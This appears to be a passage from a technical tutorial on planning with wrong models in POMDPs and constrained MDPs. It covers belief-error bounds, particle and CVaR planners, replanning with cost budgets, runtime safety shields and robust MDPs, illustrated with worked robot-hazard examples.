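Over a longer run, observations can correct a wrong prior. *Filter stability* means that two beliefs that start from different priors and use the same correct model come together as observations accumulate. The 2024 tutorial by Kara and Yüksel gives a condition for this. Let δ_T be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and δ_O the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. The expected L1 distance between the two beliefs then shrinks at every step by a factor of at most

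(1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O),

provided that the assumed prior gives positive probability to everything that the true prior allows. The condition is useful only when this factor is below 1.

For the sensor in the loading bay, δ_O is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.3. Suppose a hazard now arrives with probability 0.3 per step when there is none, and leaves with probability 0.4 when there is one. The overlap δ_T is then 0.7 and the factor is 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, so after ten steps the expected distance is at most 0.0024, even from a very bad prior. If the hazard never changes, δ_T is 0 and the factor is 1.7, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because even in that case repeated independent reports would eventually reveal whether the hazard is present.

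### A wrong model in every update

Filter stability results assume that only the prior is wrong. If the transition model T or the observation model O is wrong, each update adds a new error, and the total error in the belief depends on how quickly old errors fade compared with how quickly new ones are added.

Demirci and colleagues distinguish two cases. In *policy transfer*, the controller follows a policy planned with the wrong model but computes its beliefs with the true one. This can happen when the designer knows a detailed model that is small enough for updating beliefs but too large for planning. In the *misspecified* case, the controller also computes its beliefs with the wrong model, as a robot must when it has only a learned model.

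They measure belief error by the Wasserstein distance. With two states placed at distance 1, this is simply the difference between the two hazard probabilities. Let e_t be the expected distance at step t between the controller's belief and the correct belief, which an observer with the true model and prior would compute from the same observations and actions. Then

e_{t+1} ≤ K₂ e_t + ε_n.

The factor K₂ limits how much of the old disagreement survives a step. The term ε_n is the largest expected error that a single update with the wrong model can introduce when it starts from a correct belief, averaged over the observations that the true system produces. If K₂ is below 1, repeating the inequality gives a geometric series, and the long-run average belief error is at most

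ε_n/(1 − K₂).

The prior does not appear in this limit because its effect fades.

One formula for K₂ is (1 − δ_T)(3 − 2δ_O), computed for the true system. The influence of past states must fade quickly enough to offset the factor 3 − 2δ_O, which allows for observations that increase the difference between two beliefs. In the loading bay with fast-changing hazards, K₂ is 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72. If the transition model is right and only the 0.05 is wrong, a direct calculation gives ε_n = 0.089. The bound on the average belief error is then 0.089/(1 − 0.72) = 0.32, whereas the actual average is about 0.07.

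The formula gives pessimistic values for good sensors. A perfect sensor has δ_O = 0, which gives the largest possible factor, 3, even though a correct filter with such a sensor would identify the state after one reading. A second formula suits continuous systems whose dynamics bring states closer together. If one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most θ < 1, and the L1 distance between two states' observation distributions is at most L_O times the distance between the states, then K₂ = θ(1 + 3L_O D/2), where D is the greatest distance between two states.

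Without the true system, a planner cannot compute ε_n directly, but it can bound ε_n. Let ε_O be the largest L1 distance between the true and modelled observation distributions in any state. Then ε_n is at most Dε_T + 1.5Dε_O. In the loading bay ε_O is 0.30, so the bound is 0.45, about five times the actual ε_n. Dividing 0.45 by 0.28 gives a bound above 1 on a difference between probabilities. Such a difference can never exceed 1, so this cruder bound is uninformative here.

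### How much the wrong beliefs cost

The policy-loss theorem of Demirci and colleagues combines the belief error with the error in planning. It requires bounded sets of states and actions that include their limits, and a bounded, continuous cost that changes by at most K₁ per unit of distance between states. The distribution of the next belief must also vary continuously with the current belief and action, and γK₂ must be below 1. For a correct prior, the extra discounted cost compared with the true optimum is then at most

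2LE [γ/(1 − γ)² + 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γK₂))],

where E = 1.5D(ε_T + ε_O) and L = K₁/(1 − γK₂). The number L limits how fast the optimal cost changes with the belief. In the square brackets, the first term is the loss from a policy planned with the wrong model, which policy transfer would also incur. The second is the loss from acting on wrong beliefs. A wrong prior adds a further term proportional to its L1 distance from the true one.

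With γ = 0.9, K₁ = D = 1 and K₂ = 0.72, the bound is about 673E. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 10, so the bound is informative only when ε_T + ε_O is below about 0.01. A sharper version applies when the wrong model satisfies the same regularity conditions. For the loading bay, it gives about 260E, which would fall to 59E if the controller computed its beliefs with the true model. The theorem is more useful for showing that the loss shrinks in proportion to the model error than for predicting how large the loss will be.

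The assumptions are about the true system, which a designer cannot inspect. However, δ_T and δ_O differ from the model's overlaps by at most ε_T and ε_O, so a bound on the model error also bounds K₂.

### What fails without the assumptions

If K₂ is 1 or more, errors may accumulate instead of fading. Demirci and colleagues show this with a state that never changes and a sensor that reveals nothing. K₂ is then exactly 1, beliefs never change, and a wrong prior is never corrected. In the example of the two clear reports, the hazard does not change either, so K₂ is 2.4 and the long-run bound does not apply. The recursion still holds over a fixed number of steps, but it allows the error to more than double at each step.

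The choice of distance for measuring the sensor's error also matters. In another of their examples, the true sensor returns a random number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the hidden state. In the model, this range is divided into n narrow strips, and one state produces only numbers in the even strips while the other produces only numbers in the odd ones. The modelled and true readings are within 1/n of each other in Wasserstein distance, but their L1 distance is 1 for every n. A controller with this model becomes certain of the state after one reading. If the states were "hazard" and "no hazard" with equal probability, it would enter the bay half the time, certain that it was safe, when the true risk was 50 per cent. This is why the bounds use the L1 distance for the sensor, since no weaker measure would be sufficient.

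For the transition model, a small Wasserstein distance can be enough, but only if the sensor's readings change gradually with the state, which those of the sensor with a threshold at 1/2 do not. Kara and Yüksel's earlier work on incorrect system models fits this pattern. With a hidden state, they obtain continuity under mild conditions when the transition model converges in total variation, but need further restrictions on the dynamics and the sensor when it converges only weakly or setwise.

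### From belief error to a broken limit

The policy-loss theorem compares the controller with the best unconstrained policy, so it does not establish that a plan is feasible or close to the best feasible plan. The recursion for belief error is more useful here because it holds for every policy that depends only on past observations and actions, including one planned under a constraint.

Suppose the limited cost changes by at most K₁ per unit of distance between states. Its expected value under two beliefs then differs by at most K₁ times the Wasserstein distance between them. The long-run average of the actual cost therefore exceeds the average that the controller computes from its own beliefs by at most

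K₁ε_n/(1 − K₂).

The cost is 1 if the robot enters the bay while a hazard is present and 0 otherwise, so K₁ is 1. When hazards change quickly, a robot that enters whenever its modelled risk is below 3 per cent enters after two clear reports in a row. The correct risk is then between 10 and 12 per cent. The bound allows an average gap of 0.32 per step, but the actual gap is about 0.03 because the robot stays out on most steps.

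A limit on the average belief error is weaker than a limit on the risk of each entry. If the average error is 0.001, the error could still exceed one percentage point on up to a tenth of all steps. The robot may well enter on those steps, because it enters when the modelled risk is low, and the modelled risk is often low because the model underestimates the true risk.

The bound also compares the actual cost with the modelled risks added up during execution, not with the forecast made at planning time. In the example of the two clear reports, the planner forecasts that the robot will enter and meet a hazard on 0.125 per cent of occasions. The modelled risks during execution add up to 0.131 per cent, because two clear reports are slightly more common than the model predicts. The true figure is 2 per cent. The recursion bounds the gap between 0.131 and 2 per cent. To bound the gap between 0.125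 and 2 per cent, one can compare the joint distributions of states, observations and actions in the two systems, which Demirci and colleagues mention as an alternative. The policy is the same function of the observations in both systems, so the overlap argument of Lobel and Parr applies with ε_T + ε_O in place of ε_T. For two reports, it shows that the probability of any event differs between the systems by at most 1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28.

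Finally, the cost must change gradually with the state. If a robot's position is continuous and the cost is 1 inside a danger zone and 0 outside it, a belief error of one millimetre can change the computed risk from 0 to 1. The designer can replace this cost with one that is 1 inside the zone and falls linearly to 0 over the 50 centimetres around it. The new cost is never lower than the old one, so a limit on it also limits the risk of entering the zone. An average belief error of one centimetre then changes the expected cost by at most 0.02.

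### What particle planners guarantee

Most planners for large POMDPs represent the belief by *particles*, a finite set of weighted sampled states. They sample each particle's next state from the modelled T and multiply its weight by the observation's probability under the modelled O. Guarantees for these planners concern the error from using finitely many particles, which is a kind of solver error.

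*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a cautious planner. An ordinary planner averages the immediate cost over the whole belief, so a very costly state with a small probability may barely affect the result. The cautious planner instead uses the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of the belief. Future costs still enter as ordinary expectations, so existing planning algorithms work without other changes.

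Their theorem bounds the difference between a policy's value in the POMDP and its value in the particle version. Each step has a gap, which is the largest difference between the cumulative cost distributions under the exact belief and under the particles. The bound is the discounted sum of these gaps, multiplied by the range of the cost and by 1/α. If the cost ranges from 0 to 1, α is 0.05 and the gap is 0.001 at each of ten undiscounted steps, the values differ by at most 0.2. The factor 1/α appears only once in this bound, but it compounds at each step in methods that apply CVaR repeatedly to future values. The theorem requires bounded likelihood ratios in the observation model and samples that cover every state with positive probability under the exact belief. These conditions come from earlier work by Lim and colleagues.

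The POMDP that Pariente and Indelman call the true one in this comparison is the one the designer specified, and the particles use its transition and observation probabilities. The theorem therefore covers the distance between the particles and M̂'s exact belief. After two clear reports, ten thousand particles drawn from the prior would give a hazard probability of 0.31 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.006 percentage points. More particles would reduce the standard error but would not bring the estimate closer to the correct 4.7 per cent.

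Risk aversion does not close this gap either, because CVaR is calculated from the planner's belief, even when that belief is wrong. With a cost of 1 for entering during a hazard and α = 0.05, the CVaR after two clear reports is 0.06 under the modelled belief and 0.94 under the correct one. If the model assigns a hazard zero probability, the CVaR is zero for every α, so even the most risk-averse CVaR planner will enter.

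## Can replanning or a runtime safety filter catch the error?

A robot can observe its state after each action and compute a new plan. A separate program can also check each action before the robot carries it out. Both methods correct some of the errors that a wrong model causes, but they usually depend on a model themselves.

### What feedback repairs

Suppose a robot drives down a 50-metre aisle in steps that cover 1 metre in the model but only 0.98 metres in reality, because its wheels slip. If it never checks its position, it will be a metre short after 50 steps. If it measures its position and replans after every step, the error doesn't build up, because each new plan starts from the robot's actual position. Each prediction of the next step is then off by only 2 centimetres.

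Replanning still relies on the same wrong model. At the fork, the robot already knows where it is, and it will use a hazard probability of 0.10 however often it replans. In an unconstrained MDP, exact replanning with the same model does not change the plan, because an optimal policy already has a best action for every state. Replanning helps planners that computed only a fixed sequence of actions, or only a rough plan for distant states. When the state is hidden, the new plan starts from a belief computed partly with the wrong model, so that belief may also be wrong.

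### An online planner with a cost budget

Many planners for large POMDPs work online, choosing only the next action and then planning again. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, introduced a planner of this kind called CC-POMCP. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state, observation, reward and cost. Before each action it builds a tree of possible futures:

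1. It draws a possible current state from the belief and simulates a run. At each history h in the tree, it takes the action a with the highest score Q_R(h, a) − λQ_C(h, a) + κ√(ln N(h)/N(h, a)). Q_R and Q_C are the average total reward and cost of earlier simulated runs, and N counts visits. The last term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
2. It updates these averages with the results of the run.
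3. It adjusts the price λ of a unit of cost by adding a small multiple of Q_C(h₀, a) − ĉ, where h₀ is the current history, a is the action that now looks best there and ĉ is the remaining cost budget. The price rises if the action would exceed the budget and falls if it would leave some unspent.
4. When time runs out, it randomises among the actions whose scores nearly tie, so that the expected cost equals the budget as closely as possible.
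5. After the robot has acted, it updates the budget and starts again from the new history.

At the fork, λ rises while the shortcut scores higher and falls while the detour scores higher, so it settles near 40, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Step 4 then splits the trips evenly between the two routes.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, λ approaches the value that is optimal for the simulator as the number of simulations grows. Their algorithm draws the outcome of each executed action from the same simulator, so there is no model error and any excess cost is solver error. In one test, the planner played the video game Pong with a cost for moving the paddle away from the centre. With limits of 100, 50 and 30, its average costs were 99.9, 50.0 and 30.4. With a limit of 20, the average was 25.4, about a quarter too high.

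### Limits at every step

Replanning under an expected-cost constraint can also cause problems when the model is right. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels. Driving over rocks costs 10, and the expected cost may be at most 5. Tunnel B has no rocks. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5. A sensor reports whether Tunnel A is rocky and is right 80 per cent of the time.

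The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 otherwise. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so the optimal policy drives through A whatever the sensor reports. In half of all runs, the rover therefore accepts an expected cost of 8 although B is free of rocks. The paper calls this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". A rover that replans after a report of rocks, with its budget of 5 still unspent, chooses B. In a simplified version of the example, the original plan is worth 12 and a plan that commits to B at the start is worth 10. A rover that starts with the original plan and then replans does worse than it would under either plan.

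The paper's remedy is to limit the expected cost from every history that the policy can reach. The limit d starts at 5 and changes after each action according to

d(next history) = (d(history) − C(b, a))/γ,

where C(b, a) is the immediate cost that the planner expects under its belief b. With these limits, replanning agrees with the original plan, and if any policy satisfies them, some deterministic policy is optimal. The rover now enters A only after a report of no rocks, when its expected cost in the model is 2. If A was actually rocky with probability 0.9 before the report, the true expected cost is 6.9, which is still over the limit.

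CC-POMCP uses one penalty weight λ on cost for the whole tree, so its search is equally cautious in every situation. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi et al., 2024) gives each history its own weight and its own remaining budget. On a problem in which an agent can listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one, this reduced the share of runs over the cost budget from 59 to 27 per cent, but the average reward also fell, from −4.8 to −16.2. CC-POMCP's average cost was 0.66, below the limit of 0.9, even though most of its runs exceeded the limit.

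In a navigation task, the new planner reduced the share of runs over budget from 10 to 2 per cent. In a carbon-storage problem with a budget of zero, eight of ten runs went over budget with the original planner and nine of ten with the new one. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no safety guarantee if the search stops early.

Chance constraints can hide danger through the same kind of averaging. Suppose two future observations are equally likely, and the collision risk would be 1 per cent after the first and 9 per cent after the second. The average meets a limit of 5 per cent, but the risk after the second observation exceeds it. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) therefore requires every belief along a future sequence to be safe enough, and limits the probability of sequences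 that fail this test. The planner still computes both the beliefs and these probabilities from its own model.

### Budgets that count predictions

A cost budget could correct for a wrong model if the planner reduced it by the costs that actually occur. CC-POMCP does not do this. When the mixture in step 4 meets the budget exactly, its update simplifies to

new ĉ = (Q_C(h, a) − c̄(h, a))/γ,

where c̄(h, a) is the average immediate cost of action a in the simulations. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the simulator. The recursive limit d also subtracts a predicted cost, and Stocco and colleagues suggest estimating the costs of executed actions in the same way.

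Suppose the operator gives the robot a budget of five hazards for 100 trips, and the true hazard probability on the shortcut is 0.14. The planner subtracts 0.10 expected hazards from the budget for each shortcut trip, so it allows 50 of them. After those 50 trips, it has subtracted 5, but on average 7 hazards have occurred. Even if the robot met a hazard on each of its first ten shortcut trips, the planner would have subtracted only 1 from the budget.

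Suppose the robot takes the shortcut on every other trip until it has met five hazards, and then takes only the detour. It can never meet more than five, whatever the true probability. At p = 0.14 it averages 4.75 hazards and earns 736 over the 100 trips, close to the 743 earned by a policy planned with the true p to meet the limit on average. If p is 0.10, it earns 767 instead of 800, because it sometimes meets five hazards early and has to stop using the shortcut.

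Like the damage budget of Castellano and colleagues, this rule works without accurate probabilities. But the robot must detect every hazard, which may be difficult for near-collisions behind it, and the budget must be large enough to use in stages. If a single accident would be unacceptable, the robot learns that it has exceeded the budget only after the accident has happened.

### How long an error takes to show

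Replanning could do more if the robot first corrected its model, but a wrong probability takes a long time to detect. A one-sided test with 5 per cent false alarms and 80 per cent detection, as before, needs about 390 shortcut trips to tell p = 0.14 from 0.10. The robot meets about 54 hazards on those trips, 15 more than the model predicts.

The robot could instead check the evidence after every trip and stop once the evidence is strong enough. With the same error rates, this takes about 240 shortcut trips on average, during which the robot encounters about 33 hazards.

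Smaller errors can cause more harm before anyone notices them, because the number of trips needed to detect an error grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. To tell 0.11 from 0.10, the fixed-length test needs about 5,700 shortcut trips. By then the robot has met about 57 more hazards than predicted, almost four times as many as with the larger error.

### When one observation is enough

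If the true system and the model are both deterministic, a single wrong prediction proves the model is wrong about that action in that state. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact in an algorithm called CMAX. The algorithm is for a robot that has to reach a goal at low cost and cannot restart. The cost of each action is known and lies between 0 and 1, but the robot's model of where actions lead may be wrong.

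CMAX never corrects these predictions. It plans with the model, executes one action and compares the resulting state with the predicted one. If they differ, it adds the state and action to a list of known errors and raises their cost to |S|, the number of states. This is at least the cost of a path that visits every state, so the planner tries other routes first. Vemula and colleagues call the result the *penalised model*. Jiang proposed the idea for repeated episodes, and the penalised model extends it to robots that cannot restart.

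The robot is guaranteed to reach the goal within |S|² steps if two conditions hold. First, there must always be a path to the goal that avoids every error found so far. Second, in the model, the initial estimate of the remaining cost must never exceed the lowest cost of reaching the goal, and no action may reduce the estimate by more than that action's cost. If the planner can search |S| states before each action, the bound falls to |S|(n + 1), where n is the number of state-action pairs that the model gets wrong.

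These bounds are very loose. On a grid of 10,000 cells, the general bound is 100 million steps, but CMAX took 231 steps on average when the model left out ice on 40 per cent of the cells. With ice on 80 per cent of the cells, CMAX took 2,869 steps and a learner that used no model took 996, so planning with a mostly wrong model can be worse than using no model.

CMAX did well when the errors were confined to a few places. In a simulated task, a gripper had to push a box around obstacles that were missing from its model. CMAX succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 trials, compared with 85 per cent for a planner with an accurate model. Two planners that tried to learn corrections to the model succeeded in 15 and 50 per cent. In a physical test, a robot arm lifted a weight that was light in its model but heavy in reality. When the arm could lift the weight no higher, it carried it behind an obstacle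 instead of over it. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object.

The guarantee covers reaching the goal but not avoiding harm on the way. The robot discovers an error in its model by acting on it, and if that sends it down a staircase, it may have no path left to the goal. The method also requires deterministic outcomes, because observing one hazard at the loading bay is not enough to prove a probability wrong.

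### Runtime filters

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that handling reward and safety in a single online search is difficult because safety often requires frequent decisions, while good performance benefits from longer plans made of larger steps. A *shield* separates the two tasks by restricting the planner's actions during execution. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a pre-shield as one that gives the agent a set of allowed actions for the current state, and a post-shield as one that takes the agent's chosen action and returns the one to execute.

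A shield needs a model of everything relevant to safety, though not of rewards. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical rule. For each state s and action a, the shield computes P(s, a), the highest probability of avoiding all unsafe states for h steps if the agent starts with a. It allows a if

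P(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ,

where θ is the permitted risk. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose P is within a small amount κ of the best.

Suppose a shield at the fork permits a hazard risk of up to θ = 0.12 per trip, so it allows an action only if P is at least 0.88. With p = 0.10 in its model, P is 0.90 for the shortcut, and the shield allows it. The true p is 0.14, which gives P = 0.86, so the shield should have blocked the shortcut. If a shield uses the same model as the planner, its risk estimates are subject to the same model errors.

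Even with a correct model, this rule does not limit the risk of a whole run to θ. It ignores risks the robot has already taken, so if the true p were 0.10, a robot that took the shortcut on ten trips would meet at least one hazard with probability 0.65. The robot can also reach a state where no action meets the limit, and the shield must then allow an action that exceeds it.

As with any almost-sure constraint, enforcing an absolute ban with a shield requires only the set of possible transitions, not their probabilities. The shield would therefore correct a planner whose estimate of p was far too low, but it fails if its model omits a possible transition. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states the general condition that safety is guaranteed only if the environment conforms to the shield's assumptions.

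For example, a shield may let a robot drive towards a wall as long as it can still brake in time. At 2 m/s, a robot that can decelerate at 4 m/s² stops within half a metre. On ice, where it can decelerate at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres. If the shield assumes the higher deceleration on ice, it lets the robot come within half a metre of the wall, even with accurate measurements of position and speed. By the time the brakes fail to grip, no action can prevent the crash.

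Some systems choose between a planner and a more cautious fallback policy. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) trains a cautious policy alongside a learned model of the environment. The robot takes the planner's action only if its estimated reward is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its estimated cost is no higher. But these estimates come from networks trained as part of the same learned model, so the check can miss a hazard that those networks miss.

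### Shields built from uncertain models

A shield can allow for errors in its model's transition probabilities by using an interval for each one, which makes the model an *interval MDP*. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an interval MDP from a fixed data set, choosing the intervals so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain the true probabilities. It then computes the shield for the worst case within these intervals.

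Brorholt and colleagues update the probability intervals and the shield while the agent learns. They assume the possible transitions are known and only their probabilities are not. If an action's probability of leading to an unsafe state is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a *robust* shield uses the 30 and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the 10 and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the interval.

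In the fork example, suppose the robot met 10 hazards in 100 test trips, although the true p is 0.14, and the permitted risk is again 0.12. A shield that uses the estimate of 0.10 wrongly allows the shortcut. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error that Brorholt and colleagues also use, gives a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.24. With this interval, the robust shield correctly blocks the shortcut, while the optimistic one allows it.

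At another bay, where p really is 0.10, the robust shield would also block the shortcut. Narrowing the interval enough to allow the shortcut would take about 4,600 test trips, or about 9,200 if the 95 per cent confidence had to cover 40 transitions at once. A robot that obeys the shield can't collect this data, because the shield blocks those trips.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the loss of reward by tracking risk over the whole run. Their shield starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. At each step, the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and assigns a new budget to each possible next state. A state's budget must be at least the lowest worst-case risk the agent can achieve from that state, and an unsafe state's budget is 1. The shield allows the choice only if the expected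 new budget, computed with the worst-case transition probabilities in the uncertainty set, is no larger than the current budget.

With a budget of 0.05 and the interval from 0 to 0.24, the robot may take the shortcut with probability x as long as 0.24x ≤ 0.05, so it can take it on at most about 21 per cent of trips. If it does so at that rate and the true p is 0.14, it causes about 0.03 hazards per trip and earns 6.8. The best policy within the budget earns 7.43. With a shield that blocked the shortcut altogether, the robot would earn 6.

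Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every model in the uncertainty set. If the set contains the true system with 95 per cent confidence, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence. In their experiments, these shields kept agents safe in unknown MDPs, and rewards rose with the number of samples. Shields built from single estimates of the probabilities could let agents violate the safety requirement.

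The intervals account for sampling error but not for a missing variable such as ice. After 5,000 summer test trips without a hazard, the 95 per cent interval for p is 0 to 0.02, so even the robust shield allows the shortcut on icy days.

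## Can planning for the worst case restore the guarantee?

A robust shield blocks an action if it is too dangerous under any model in a set. A planner can apply the same test to a whole policy before the robot sets off. The planner's guarantees then hold as long as the true system is in the set, even if it differs from the nominal model.

### Planning for a set of models

A *robust MDP* has an uncertainty set U of transition functions in place of a single one. A policy's robust value is the lowest value it has under any model in the set,

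V_π(s) = min_{P ∈ U} V_π^P(s),

and robust planning looks for the policy with the highest robust value. If the true system is in U, the policy earns at least this much in execution.

The standard solution method goes back to two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. It adds a minimum to the optimality equation:

V(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + γ min_{P ∈ U(s, a)} Σ_s′ P(s′) V(s′)].

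Here U(s, a) contains every next-state distribution that the set allows for action a in state s. Researchers describe the minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent called *nature*, who picks the worst distribution after the planner picks an action.

Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 8 and 2 with modelled probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 7.8. If the true distribution may differ from the modelled one by an L1 distance of up to 0.2, the worst case is a shift of 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst. This lowers the average to 7.0, which is the value the planner uses. As in ordinary value iteration, each round of updates multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

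### Rectangularity

In the equation, nature chooses a distribution for each state and action independently of its other choices. A set that allows every combination of these choices is *(s, a)-rectangular*. A set is *s-rectangular* if nature's choices in different states are independent, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the equation's solution need not equal the robust value for a general set. Rectangularity makes the two equal and ensures that some optimal policy needs no memory. It is also close to necessary, because if the equation gives the right value for every policy, an equivalent problem exists with an s-rectangular set.

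The price is pessimism, because a rectangular set can include combinations that nobody believes possible. Suppose a supply of parts is on shelf A or shelf B and stays there all day. The robot makes ten trips, checks one shelf on each, and earns 1 whenever it finds a part. The state includes the number of the trip. The best guarantee depends on what nature may do:

| What nature may choose | Reward the robot can guarantee |
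|---|---|
| One shelf for the whole day | 9.5 |
| A new shelf for each trip (s-rectangular) | 5 |
| The contents of each shelf separately on each trip ((s, a)-rectangular) | 0 |

In the first case, the robot picks a shelf at random on the first trip and can pick the right one on every later trip. In the second, it can do no better than pick at random on every trip. In the third, both shelves may be empty every time.

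Guaranteeing 9.5 also requires memory. A policy that depends only on the trip number can guarantee at most 5, even if the parts never move. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with the general result that policies may need to depend on history when the set is not rectangular.

Computation also becomes harder without s-rectangularity. According to Li and colleagues, Wiesemann and colleagues showed that even evaluating one fixed policy is then *NP-hard*. This means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds for finitely many states and a set described by linear inequalities.

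*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard even with only two candidate models. The proof uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For each number, the policy chooses which of the two models will incur that number as a cost, so its worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums. The lowest worst-case cost is half the total exactly when an equal split exists, so finding the best policy also solves the splitting problem. A policy that tosses a fair coin for every number avoids this difficulty, since its expected cost is half the total in both models. But the paper also constructs a problem in which a randomised policy is better than every policy close to it and still not optimal.

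*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that even with a convex, rectangular set, the discounted problem is at least as hard as finding the winner of a parity game, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. This matters less in practice because, for a fixed γ, a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in a modest number of rounds.

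### Adding a limit

A *robust CMDP* requires a policy to stay within every limit under every model in the set:

maximise min_{P ∈ U} V_P(π), subject to max_{P ∈ U} C_P(π) ≤ d.

The feasibility certificate then guarantees that C_M(π) ≤ d if M ∈ U. This condition can be true, and it replaces M = M̂, which almost never is.

Suppose the operator at the fork knows only that the shortcut's hazard probability p is between 0.06 and 0.14. The worst case for the limit is 0.14, so the robust policy is the one that was best for p = 0.14. It takes the shortcut on 35.7 per cent of trips and earns 7.43, whatever p turns out to be.

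| True p | Hazards per trip (limit 0.05) | Best reward within the limit | Best reward minus 7.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.021 | 9.33 | 1.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.036 | 8.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.14 | 0.050 | 7.43 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.071 | 7.00 | −0.43 |

The policy is feasible for every p in the set. If the nominal 0.10 is right, it does worse than the optimal policy by 0.57 per trip. At p = 0.20, which is outside the set, the robot exceeds the limit by more than 40 per cent, so the guarantee depends on the operator choosing a set that contains the true p. But if the set is too wide, no policy may be feasible for all of it. For example, if the detour's hazard probability could be anything up to 0.06, neither route would be certain to meet the limit, and no policy would be feasible for the whole set.

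Rectangularity also makes the planner more cautious about constraints. Suppose the shortcut passes two loading bays that share one forklift crew. The hazard probability is p at the first bay and 0.20 − p at the second, with p again between 0.06 and 0.14. The crew cannot be in both places, so a shortcut trip causes 0.20 hazards on average, whatever the value of p. The robot could take the shortcut on 25 per cent of trips and earn 7.00. A rectangular set leaves out this link and allows 0.14 at both bays, for a total of 0.28. The robot then takes the shortcut on only 18 per cent of trips and earns 6.71.

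Planning for the worst case can also protect against a missing variable. In the icy-floor example, the hazard probability was 0.5 on icy days and 0 on others. An uncertainty set that allows any probability from 0 to 0.5 on each trip includes every pattern of icy days. A robot that takes the shortcut on 10 per cent of trips then causes at most 0.05 hazards per trip, even if all its shortcut trips fall on icy days. It earns 6.4, far below the 9.6 that a robot with an ice sensor could earn. The operator also needs to know that the hazard probability never exceeds 0.5, which is hard to know when the model leaves out the variable that determines it.

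### Two worst cases at once

Robust MDPs with (s, a)-rectangular sets and ordinary CMDPs both have efficient solution methods, but neither method carries over to robust CMDPs, which combine the two. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) explains that an expected-cost limit can violate Bellman's principle, which dynamic programming relies on, and that taking the minimum over models removes the convexity that linear programming needs. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even deciding whether a robust CMDP with an (s, a)-rectangular set has any feasible policy is NP-hard.

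The remaining option is the *Lagrangian method*, which replaces the limit with a penalty of λ for each unit by which the policy misses it. In an ordinary CMDP, with the right λ, the best penalised score equals the best reward within the limit. This property is called *strong duality*. At the fork with p = 0.10, both values are 8 when λ = 40. Strong duality holds because the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so every mixture of two of them belongs to some policy. In a robust problem, the worst-case model changes with the policy, and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the occupancy measures under these worst-case models can form a non-convex set.

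*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which strong duality fails. The example can be read as a robot that is either working or charging. Each step of work earns 1. A working robot can carry on or ask for a charger, which it gets with a probability q between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of charging, it returns to work. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the operator requires an expected discounted total of at least 0.1 charging steps.

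If the robot asks with probability x, its total reward is 1/(0.5 + 0.25qx) and its total charging is 0.5qx/(0.5 + 0.25qx). The worst case for reward is q = 0.75, because the robot then spends the most time away from work. The worst case for charging is q = 0.25.

| Policy | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed charging | Penalised score at λ = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Ask with probability 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
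| Always ask | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

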